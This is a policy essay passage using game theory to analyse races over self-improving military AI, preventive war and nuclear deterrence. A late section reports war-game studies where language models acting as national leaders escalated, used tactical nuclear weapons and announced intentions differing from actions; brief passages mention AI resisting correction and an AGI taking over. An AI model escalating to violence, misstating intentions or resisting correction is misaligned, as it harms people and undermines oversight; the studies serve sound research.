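A small game makes the reasoning exact. Two rival states each choose whether to deploy a self-improving system or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one deploys, it gains 10 and its rival loses 20. If both deploy, these advantages cancel out. Each deployed system also has a probability p of causing an accident that costs both states 100, such as a cyber agent that spreads and shuts down power grids in both countries. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. State A can expect these scores:

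| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −20 − 100p |
| A deploys | 10 − 100p | −200p |

If B holds back, A gets 10 − 100p by deploying and 0 by holding back, so A does better by deploying when p is below 0.10. If B deploys, A gets −200p by deploying and −20 − 100p by holding back, so A does better by deploying when p is below 0.20. B faces the same choice, so both deploy when p is below 0.10, neither deploys when p is above 0.20, and between those values each does better by deploying only if the other does.

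| p | Both hold back | A deploys alone | B deploys alone | Both deploy | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | −25 | −10 | Deploy, whatever B does |
| 0.15 | 0 | −5 | −35 | −30 | Do the same as B |
| 0.25 | 0 | −15 | −45 | −50 | Hold back, whatever B does |

When p is 0.05, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by deploying, whatever the other does, yet if both deploy, each gets −10 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. Trust alone cannot solve this, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would gain by deploying.

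When p is 0.15, the two states are in an assurance game. Each prefers mutual restraint, even to deploying alone, but will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable. When p is 0.25, A holds back even if B has already deployed, because A loses 20 by falling behind, but a second system would add 25 to the expected losses from accidents.

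In an assurance game, the more dangerous the system (the higher p is), the less the states need to trust each other. If A thinks B will deploy with probability q, A does better by holding back as long as q is below 10p − 1. That threshold is 20% at p = 0.12, 50% at p = 0.15 and 80% at p = 0.18.

The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 come from dividing the gain of 10 and the loss of 20 by the harm from an accident, which is set at 100. If that harm were 1,000, the thresholds would fall to 0.01 and 0.02. The game is an assurance game only because the loss from falling behind is larger than the gain from getting ahead. If the gain were 20 and the loss 10, each state in the middle range would want to deploy only if the other did not, which game theorists call a game of chicken.

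Frozen models that people update often would also change the result. If they captured four-fifths of the advantage, the gain would fall to 2, the loss to 4, and the thresholds to 0.02 and 0.04. A good substitute can thus lead to restraint even between states that do not trust each other.

### What leaders believe about the risk

Nobody knows p for a weapon that no one has fielded, so leaders act on their own estimates, which may differ. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start the competition. Suppose A's leaders put the risk at 0.05 and B's put it at 0.15. A will deploy regardless of what B does. B's leaders expect this, so they will deploy too, although they think A is reckless and would have held back if A had.

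Two governments can start a race to deploy self-improving AI even when both are worried about it. If each puts the risk at 0.15 but suspects the other of being confident that the AI is safe, each may deploy out of caution. Leaders therefore need to know both how large the danger is and what their rivals believe about it.

Hegseth's January memo for the Department of War ranks slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. He also told officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war, and ordered measures of how fast the leading projects deploy new versions. The public text includes no matching order to measure accidents. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy. An organisation that measures speed but not accidents can easily keep believing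 that p is low.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, theorizes that such beliefs change in stages. People often trust a new technology more than its performance deserves, then trust it too little after some disappointments. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence. Under this theory, leaders' estimates of p in the game would start too low, rise too high and then settle near the true value.

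On this account, the most dangerous time is when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Horowitz adds that rapid technical progress might shorten this period by making systems reliable sooner, while very slow progress might keep armed forces from deploying them at all. He is writing about AI in nuclear forces, where he says evidence is scarce. His theory assumes that a technology changes slowly enough for its users to learn its weaknesses. A system that changes every week could keep its users overconfident, because their experience would always be of an earlier version.

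### A race in which safety is a choice

In the two-state game, p is fixed, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who choose how much danger to accept. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

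Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by taking more risk.

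Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

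If everyone's capability is public, the safety of the leading team depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety, and it will want to do so unless the leader has already reduced s to Δ/e. At full enmity, a leader ahead by only 0.1 therefore settles on a safety level of 0.1, with a 90% chance of disaster. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster for four sample races:

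| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Greater enmity always raises the risk of disaster, and extra teams usually raise it too. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

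Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak must gamble to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to take more risks too. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on enmity and on µ, as the last two rows show. A state that boasts about its progress, or steals information about a rival's, could therefore make both sides less careful.

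The model leaves out much that matters for weapons. In it, no team can decline to race, the first to finish takes the whole prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real war, a carelessly built system on the losing side could cause one too. The model also covers only the race to build an AI, and a state could win that race without ever using the AI to attack.

There is some historical evidence that haste makes military technology less safe. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard because of schedule pressure. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, so the pressure in this case came from domestic budgets rather than a foreign rival.

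### When human approval becomes a handicap

Pressure to fight faster could also lead a state to deploy weapons it would rather not. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* identifies two features of autonomous weapons that matter for stability: greater speed and reduced human control over battlefield decisions. The two are connected, because removing people is one way to gain speed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes how combat could accelerate until people cannot react fast enough, which would make a human supervisor a liability.

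Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' fully automatic weapons make decisions faster, even if those decisions are bad. Scharre thinks that people and machines together make the best decisions. But a side that makes good decisions may still lose to a faster one, so each side has a reason to automate a little more whenever the other does. He compares this to predators and prey both evolving to run faster, with neither gaining a lasting advantage.

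In financial markets, automated trading at superhuman speed contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden, violent price swings, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading automatically. States have no regulator above them that could impose such a pause in a war. According to Scharre, a state's forces could act faster than its political leaders can give orders, which would make a war hard to limit or end.

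Speed also makes falling behind more dangerous. NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar with Horowitz, notes that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker victory but also quicker defeat. He warned that fear of such a defeat could tempt leaders of nuclear states to automate their first-strike forces. In the two-state game, this fear would appear as a larger loss for the state that holds back, which would make deployment attractive at higher levels of risk.

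The weapons discussed so far act quickly. A self-improving weapon would also adapt quickly, which would matter more the more often the enemy changed its methods. Suppose an enemy alters its jamming once a week, and a drone fails after each change until it has new software. With an overnight update that takes 12 hours, the drone works 93% of the time. If it could learn the new pattern by itself in an hour, it would work 99% of the time, a small gain in return for a new kind of risk. If the enemy changes its jamming every day, the figures are 50% and 96%. If the jamming changes every 12 hours, a drone that relies on overnight updates never works, because each update arrives just as the jamming changes again.

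How fast each army needs to adapt depends on how fast its enemy does. When one army begins to adapt daily, its enemy's overnight updates go from adequate to poor, which gives the enemy a reason to speed up too. A weapon that learns in the field could therefore go from unnecessary to valuable within a single war, even though neither side wanted that outcome. The example assumes that the drone learns the right lesson, which jamming and poor feedback would make difficult.

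Human approval is only part of the delay in updating a system. If retraining takes ten hours and approval takes one, removing approval shortens the cycle by 9%. If automation cuts retraining to ten minutes, removing that hour of approval shortens the cycle by 86%. The pressure to remove people from the update process would therefore come after armed forces had automated most of the other steps.

The faster side may not always win. Horowitz argues that the winners in periods of technological change have generally been those who worked out how to use a new technology, more than those who concentrated on the technology itself. He also points out that faster machines can give people more time. If software detects a missile launch sooner, a leader has longer to decide whether the warning is real. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* argues that machines may outfly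 people, but deterrence still depends on a human ability to imagine what comes next. Faster detection or interception is therefore a poor reason to remove human judgement from the decision to attack.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics accept that AI could give its owner enormous power and argue that this makes racing irrational. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses the proposal that the United States should race China to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper adopts the assumptions of the race's advocates that the first such system would let its owner overpower every other military, and that governments understand this.

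Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. The state building the system could also lose control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, perhaps by improving itself, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. Such rapid improvement would leave its owner the least time to develop controls, and a system that could defeat every military could also defeat its owner's. Even if the system obeyed, the few people who commanded it would gain enough power over their own country to make a coup far easier, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

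If these dangers are serious, a state gains nothing by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance, about 11%, that its rival will also hold back. This threshold is low because the payoff from mutual restraint is so high. If that payoff were 3, the threshold would be 50%.

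Katzke and Futerman give an example of how the race could still happen. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if the United States abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. The United States also considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Racing is then the lesser danger for the United States, although it threatens all of humanity. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two states could lower the 20% chance by agreeing not to build superintelligence and checking each other's compliance.

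They think such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They accept that this could change if developers learned to train such systems at smaller or scattered sites. They are much less hopeful about military AI in general, since inspectors could rarely separate military from civilian uses and close inspection would expose other secrets. Inspectors would face this difficulty with a learning drone or a cyber agent.

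The model of Armstrong and colleagues implies that openness also carries a risk. Inspections build trust when they confirm that a rival has stopped work, but they may cause alarm if they reveal that the rival was only weeks behind. If the agreement later fails, both sides will know how close the race is. An agreement would work better if inspectors could confirm compliance without learning much about capability.

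Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent people in every cognitive field. They model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

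They dispute those payoffs. They list five dangers that rest on largely separate assumptions:

- an AGI with the wrong goals takes over
- somebody uses an obedient AGI to seize power
- rivals start a war to prevent one state from getting AGI
- rapid disruption brings down institutions one after another
- people gradually hand over control because competition rewards it

A reader who rejects one of these dangers still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 3% chance of occurring, for example, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. If such dangers reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to less than 3, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest. If it could not, the value of racing alone would be lower still.

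Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most useful point for the two-state game is that a state's conduct affects what its rival does. The game treats the probability that B will deploy as something A can estimate but not change. But if A announces a crash programme, B has more reason to begin one, and A may later take B's programme as proof that it was right to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

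Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a serious reply from supporters of a race, who argue that research on controlling advanced AI may require advanced AI, either to study or to do some of the research. If so, slowing development would also slow safety work, and restraint would improve safety less than it appears to. This is a reason to build and study powerful systems, but not to attack anyone with them.

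Both critiques are most persuasive about superintelligence, because they depend on the possibility of catastrophe. A drone swarm that learns in the field poses a smaller risk. Suppose a state gains 2 by deploying one, loses 4 by going without one when its rival has it, and loses only 10 in an accident, such as an attack on friendly troops. Deployment is then the best choice whatever the rival does, as long as the risk of an accident is below 20%. States could therefore fall into a prisoner's dilemma over learning drones and similar weapons. Competition supports the third premise best for these systems, which offer the smallest military advantage. For systems that might bring a decisive strategic advantage, the same logic gives frightened but well-informed states a strong reason to cooperate.

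### Whether the present rivalry is an arms race

In all these models, states watch each other and respond. Scharre accepts that states compete over military AI but denies that this amounts to an arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is about 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget.

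That estimate is too old to settle the matter in 2026. It also may not measure what matters most, since private companies pay for most AI development and armed forces can adopt the results at far lower cost. By contrast, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued from Cold War experience, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, that autonomous weapons were bound to cause an arms race. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an arms race, since Scharre himself warns of an "arms race in speed" and a "race to the bottom" on safety, neither of which requires a surge in military budgets.

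Armed forces take up new technology slowly, which is better evidence against a headlong race. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's ambitions and actual use. The January strategy was the department's third plan in four years to accelerate AI, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The repeated plans probably mean that adoption has been slower than the department's leaders wanted.

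A weapons program can move slowly overall and still rush a dangerous step. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first operational deployment, yet Scharre notes that production began before the first test flight. A military could likewise spend years on contracts and data systems for a self-improving weapon, then rush the final checks because a rival seemed close.

Leaders can add to this pressure by how they describe the competition. Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" because it may encourage rivals to take shortcuts. Hegseth's memo for the Department of War uses that phrase. Officials in Beijing and Moscow can read the memo, and in an assurance game they judge partly from such statements whether the United States will hold back.

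## Fear: acting before a rival does

In the two-state game, each government tries to avoid falling behind. Fear is more urgent because it concerns one rival and leaves little time to act. A government that expects a rival to dominate, strike or defeat it may accept risks that it would refuse in ordinary competition. No government is publicly known to have had to decide whether to take such risks with a self-improving system, so the argument relies on theory, the history of nuclear weapons and simulated crises.

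### Three fears and what each could prompt

A state that fears a rival's AI will eventually bring the rival a decisive strategic advantage may launch a preventive attack to weaken it while it still can. If the state thinks the rival is about to attack, it may strike pre-emptively. If it is already losing a war, it may use an untested system as a last resort. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned several papers on such dangers for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). One contributor, Karl Mueller, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not.

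A state could launch a preventive attack with existing weapons, so fear of self-improving AI could start a war in which nobody uses it. Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power lines and researchers among the possible targets, and missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination among the possible methods.

A preventive attack is more likely to involve offensive use of AI if the attacker is the state that already has it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely overall, but they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state with a monopoly would have a powerful system and a reason to use it against other countries' laboratories.

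Whether a state pre-empts depends on how much it gains by striking first. Suppose it loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. It does better by striking if it puts the chance of an attack above 60%. If a cyber agent could disable the rival's radar and command networks, the loss from striking first might fall to 20, which would lower the threshold to 20%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side has reason to fear that the other will strike first out of fear.

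However, a self-improving agent is a doubtful choice for a first strike, which has to work the first time. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, adds that cyber penetration should make armed forces less confident about any complex operation, because they may not know whether an enemy has compromised their networks. If both sides have this doubt, he thinks the effect could be mildly peaceful.

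An unreliable weapon is more tempting to a state that is losing. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of defeat, which it counts as a loss of 100. An untested system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which the country counts as a loss of 200. Otherwise, the system reduces the chance of defeat to 70%. Using it raises the country's expected loss from 90 to 96, so the country should not use it. But a leader who would lose power or die in either a defeat or a catastrophe may count each as a loss of 100. For that leader, using the system lowers the expected loss from 90 to 76.

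Last-resort use is therefore the clearest way fear could lead a state to deploy a self-improving weapon. It requires only a desperate leader and a nearly ready system, which does not have to be very good. Mueller cites Japan, which desperation drove into a disastrous war in 1941. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate, although that would be a motive for preventive attack in peacetime.

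### The commitment problem

A leading state could try to calm its rivals by promising not to exploit its lead. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses a 1995 paper by Fearon to explain why such a promise might fail. War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. Fearon argued that rational states fight anyway mainly because they have private information about their strength and resolve, which they may misrepresent, or because they may be unable to commit to a deal.

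Suppose two states, A and B, share something that yields 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 100 from the war whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 500 − 100 = 400 to each, while an even split is worth 500, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose that after the first year A will have an AI that raises its chance of winning a war to 90%. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10 to B, so A could take everything without resistance. Even if A gave B all of the first year's 100, B would get only 100 from peace, compared with 400 from fighting now. An even split for all ten years would be better for both states than war, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep sharing after the first year, so B attacks.

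Nuclear weapons can change this result. They make war far more destructive, and in this example B has no reason to attack if war costs it 400 or more. They can also preserve B's bargaining power after A has pulled ahead, because A cannot safely take everything from a state that can still destroy its cities. So whether the commitment problem leads to war depends heavily on whether nuclear forces would survive advances in AI.

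A state that expects a rival to deploy a very powerful AI can accept it, seek an agreement beforehand or threaten coercion. States have accepted similar shifts in power before. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb, and Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. An agreement could set safety tests and limit how the rival uses its AI, but it would face the same commitment problem. Coercion could start with sanctions, move to secret sabotage and end in air strikes, as it did with Iran's nuclear programme. Each step might only delay the rival, and each could provoke a response that neither side wanted.

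Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, this argument begins with the claim that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Mueller gives reasons to doubt that China would act on such a fear. Its leaders might prefer to let the United States develop superintelligence first, then steal the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control a system developed by a private company.

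Delaney considers the risk of war in the period before AGI significant, while Burdette and Demelash consider it low. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race to AGI as a game in which the United States and China would both do best by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the outcome less stable. These results follow from the payoffs the model assumes, which real governments may not have.

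Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to the risk of war than how close AGI really is. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430* that advisers who tell leaders AI may transform the balance of power could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack.

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Separating openness from speed makes their views easier to reconcile. Openness could reduce false alarms, but speed would give governments less time to recognise any that occurred.

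### Whether AI could overcome nuclear weapons

To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, a state would need a way to avoid retaliation. Fearon sees two ways to do this and considers both unlikely. The state could destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or build an almost perfect defence against them. In a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons, then destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

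Suppose a state has hidden 200 weapons, and an AI gives its enemy a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance per weapon, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. Assuming independence can make the attack look harder or easier than it is, because a single breakthrough in tracking submarines could expose a whole fleet, while a single software fault could ruin the entire attack.

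A cyber attack on command systems would spare the attacker the search for individual weapons, but Fearon thinks the effects would probably be temporary. The attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered. States can also disconnect more of their nuclear systems from outside networks and distribute codes on paper. To get past missile defences, a threatened state could use decoys, missiles that change course, underwater drones, or bombs smuggled into the enemy's country. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

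A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how AI might find submarines from tiny changes in water temperature or traces of their wakes. But AI could also help a state hide its weapons, for example by directing underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature or by inserting false images into an enemy's satellite data. The commentary concludes that any decisive lead in this contest could be brief and hard to measure at the time. A state unsure whether it could destroy its enemy's weapons might hesitate to attack, but the same uncertainty could drive both sides to build more weapons.

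Governments would be less certain of a rival's progress than they were at the start of the nuclear age. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. A government would have no comparable way to detect that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. It might attack because of a false alarm, or learn of a real advance too late to respond.

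Fearon's argument applies only to states with well-hidden nuclear forces. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each weapon, the same calculation gives it an 82% chance of destroying all the weapons of a country that had 20, although the remaining 18% chance of losing a city may still deter it. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well could gain a real military advantage against countries without nuclear weapons, which are the majority, or in a fight over less vital territory.

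His argument also assumes that defenders have time to respond. This assumption is weakest if AI improves itself rapidly, particularly in cyber operations. Physical weapons still take time to design, build and learn to use, however capable the AI. A decisive advantage over a major nuclear power looks unlikely in the near term, but a false belief that one is close looks considerably more likely and could be enough to start a war.

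### What AI models do in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of states in war games to see how they handle such fears. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games among invented nations, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

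In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which stronger models have since replaced, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

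Every game involved nuclear threats or displays of force. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Some of Payne's scenarios closely match the three fears. In games about a rising power and a declining one, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. The fear of losing had the clearest effect on GPT-5.2. When games had no set final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them and won none against the other models. When they had one, it used the weapons in every game and won 75%.

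GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but did not choose it. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation escalated both to all-out war. This is a fair illustration of how a last resort can go further than a leader intends, although the researcher built the accidents into the game.

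Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatened it in 8% to 22%. Nuclear choices rose significantly in three models, by four to eight percentage points, when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

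Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the gap between fewer than 2% of answers and 64% of games cannot come only from using different models. Part of the gap arises because one figure counts answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn would add up to about 27% over a game. The rest probably reflects the design of Payne's games, in which players faced an opponent who kept escalating and each game ended with a winner and a loser.

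There are two reasons not to treat these results as forecasts of what governments would do. First, the models' answers are unstable. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Second, the study had no human answers for comparison.

A study's instructions can also produce the behaviour it appears to discover. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified bold action by citing the scenario's explicit statement that the opportunity might not come again. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, which makes it harder to attribute a model's erratic play to the model itself. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories that came with them, because the stories differed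 too.

A model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. It has no generals who might refuse an order, no allies to consult and no family in the capital. It was also trained on a great deal of strategic theory and fiction about nuclear war, and may reproduce either. The models in Payne's games used nuclear weapons frequently, whereas real governments have gone through many crises since 1945 without using one. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the advice a government might get from such a model in a crisis than about what the government would do.

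Human wargames avoid some of these problems. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they are valuable partly because they show how and why players reach decisions, which depends on the players' professional experience and tolerance for risk. But the players still know they are in a game. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a series of RAND exercises on advanced AI. The scenario was a "robot insurgency", so the exercises are more relevant to loss of control than to whether a frightened government would attack a rival.

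### Which promises a rival could believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They accept that nobody knows whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, but they worry that a rival might believe it could and risk a war to prevent it.

Patell and Guest draw on the theory of costly signals, which holds that an action is more convincing if a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take it.

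| Form of reassurance | Example | Could an aggressive state fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private assurances | Diplomats say that the country has no hostile plans | Yes, at almost no cost |
| A cost paid now, whatever happens | Extra spending on research into making AI follow its rules | Yes |
| A cost paid later, whatever happens | Years of upkeep for the same programme | Yes |
| A penalty for breaking a promise | A public pledge backed by law | Yes, if domination is worth more than the penalty |
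| A deposit lost by breaking a promise | AI chips held in another country | Harder, if the deposit is large and safe from seizure |
| Removing the ability to attack | Weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | No, if rivals can verify the limit |

Rivals cannot tell whether a state's intentions are good from a sacrifice that is the same whatever the state does later. Avoiding a preventive war is worth more to an aggressive state than to a restrained one, because the aggressive state also keeps its chance to dominate everyone else. It would therefore make any sacrifice for peace that a restrained state would make.

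Penalties for breaking a promise work better in principle, but they have to exceed the gains from domination. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the country benefits. Other governments may be unable to punish a state that has become far stronger than they are. A promise can also fail because leaders change, or because overwhelming power changes what the same leaders want.

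Holding chips abroad would give the United States something material to lose if it attacked. It could keep using the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them in response. The chips would have to stay there indefinitely, since an aggressor could otherwise wait to get them back before attacking. There would also have to be enough of them to matter to a country that AI had made much richer, and the host would have to destroy them before American forces could take them.

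The strongest reassurance for a rival would be to make an attack impossible. In theory, developers could do this by building AI that refused to help dominate another country. Self-improvement makes this especially difficult, because the AI would also have to refuse to help build any successor without the same limits. Nobody can yet make such rules hold reliably over many generations of AI, and a rival would have to check that there was no secret system without them. The safeguard might also create a new danger, because an AI that protects its rules from change may resist people who need to correct it.

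Some weaker measures are available now. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, limiting the secrecy of AI-based weapons programmes, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. The legal wording would matter. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A rapid attack by AI might meet neither condition. Announcing new limits might even alarm rivals, who could infer that such weapons were close.

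Patell and Guest think that a combination of weak measures could be enough, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that the worst will happen. In the earlier example, State B gets 500 from ten years of equal sharing, 400 from fighting now, and only 50 if A takes everything after an equally shared first year. B should fight only if it thinks the chance of A taking everything is above about 22%. Suppose B sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that A will get it if so, and a 60% chance that A would then exploit it. The combined chance is 29%, so B attacks. If reassurance reduces the last figure to 40%, the combined chance falls to 19%, which is below the threshold, and B does not attack.

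A promise may also need to hold only until the rival catches up. This makes reassurance more practical than the hardest version of the commitment problem implies, though it would help little once a war had begun. The threatened state can also reduce its own fear. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new enemy weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

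## Why armed forces distrust a weapon that changes itself

A commander planning an attack has to know roughly what each weapon will do. Infantry advance trusting that the drones overhead will hit the enemy's trench and not their own. If a drone does something unexpected, it may kill friendly troops or civilians, and the commander has to answer for it. Armed forces therefore test weapons before using them and train crews on the version that passed. A weapon that modifies itself in use makes the test results and the training outdated.

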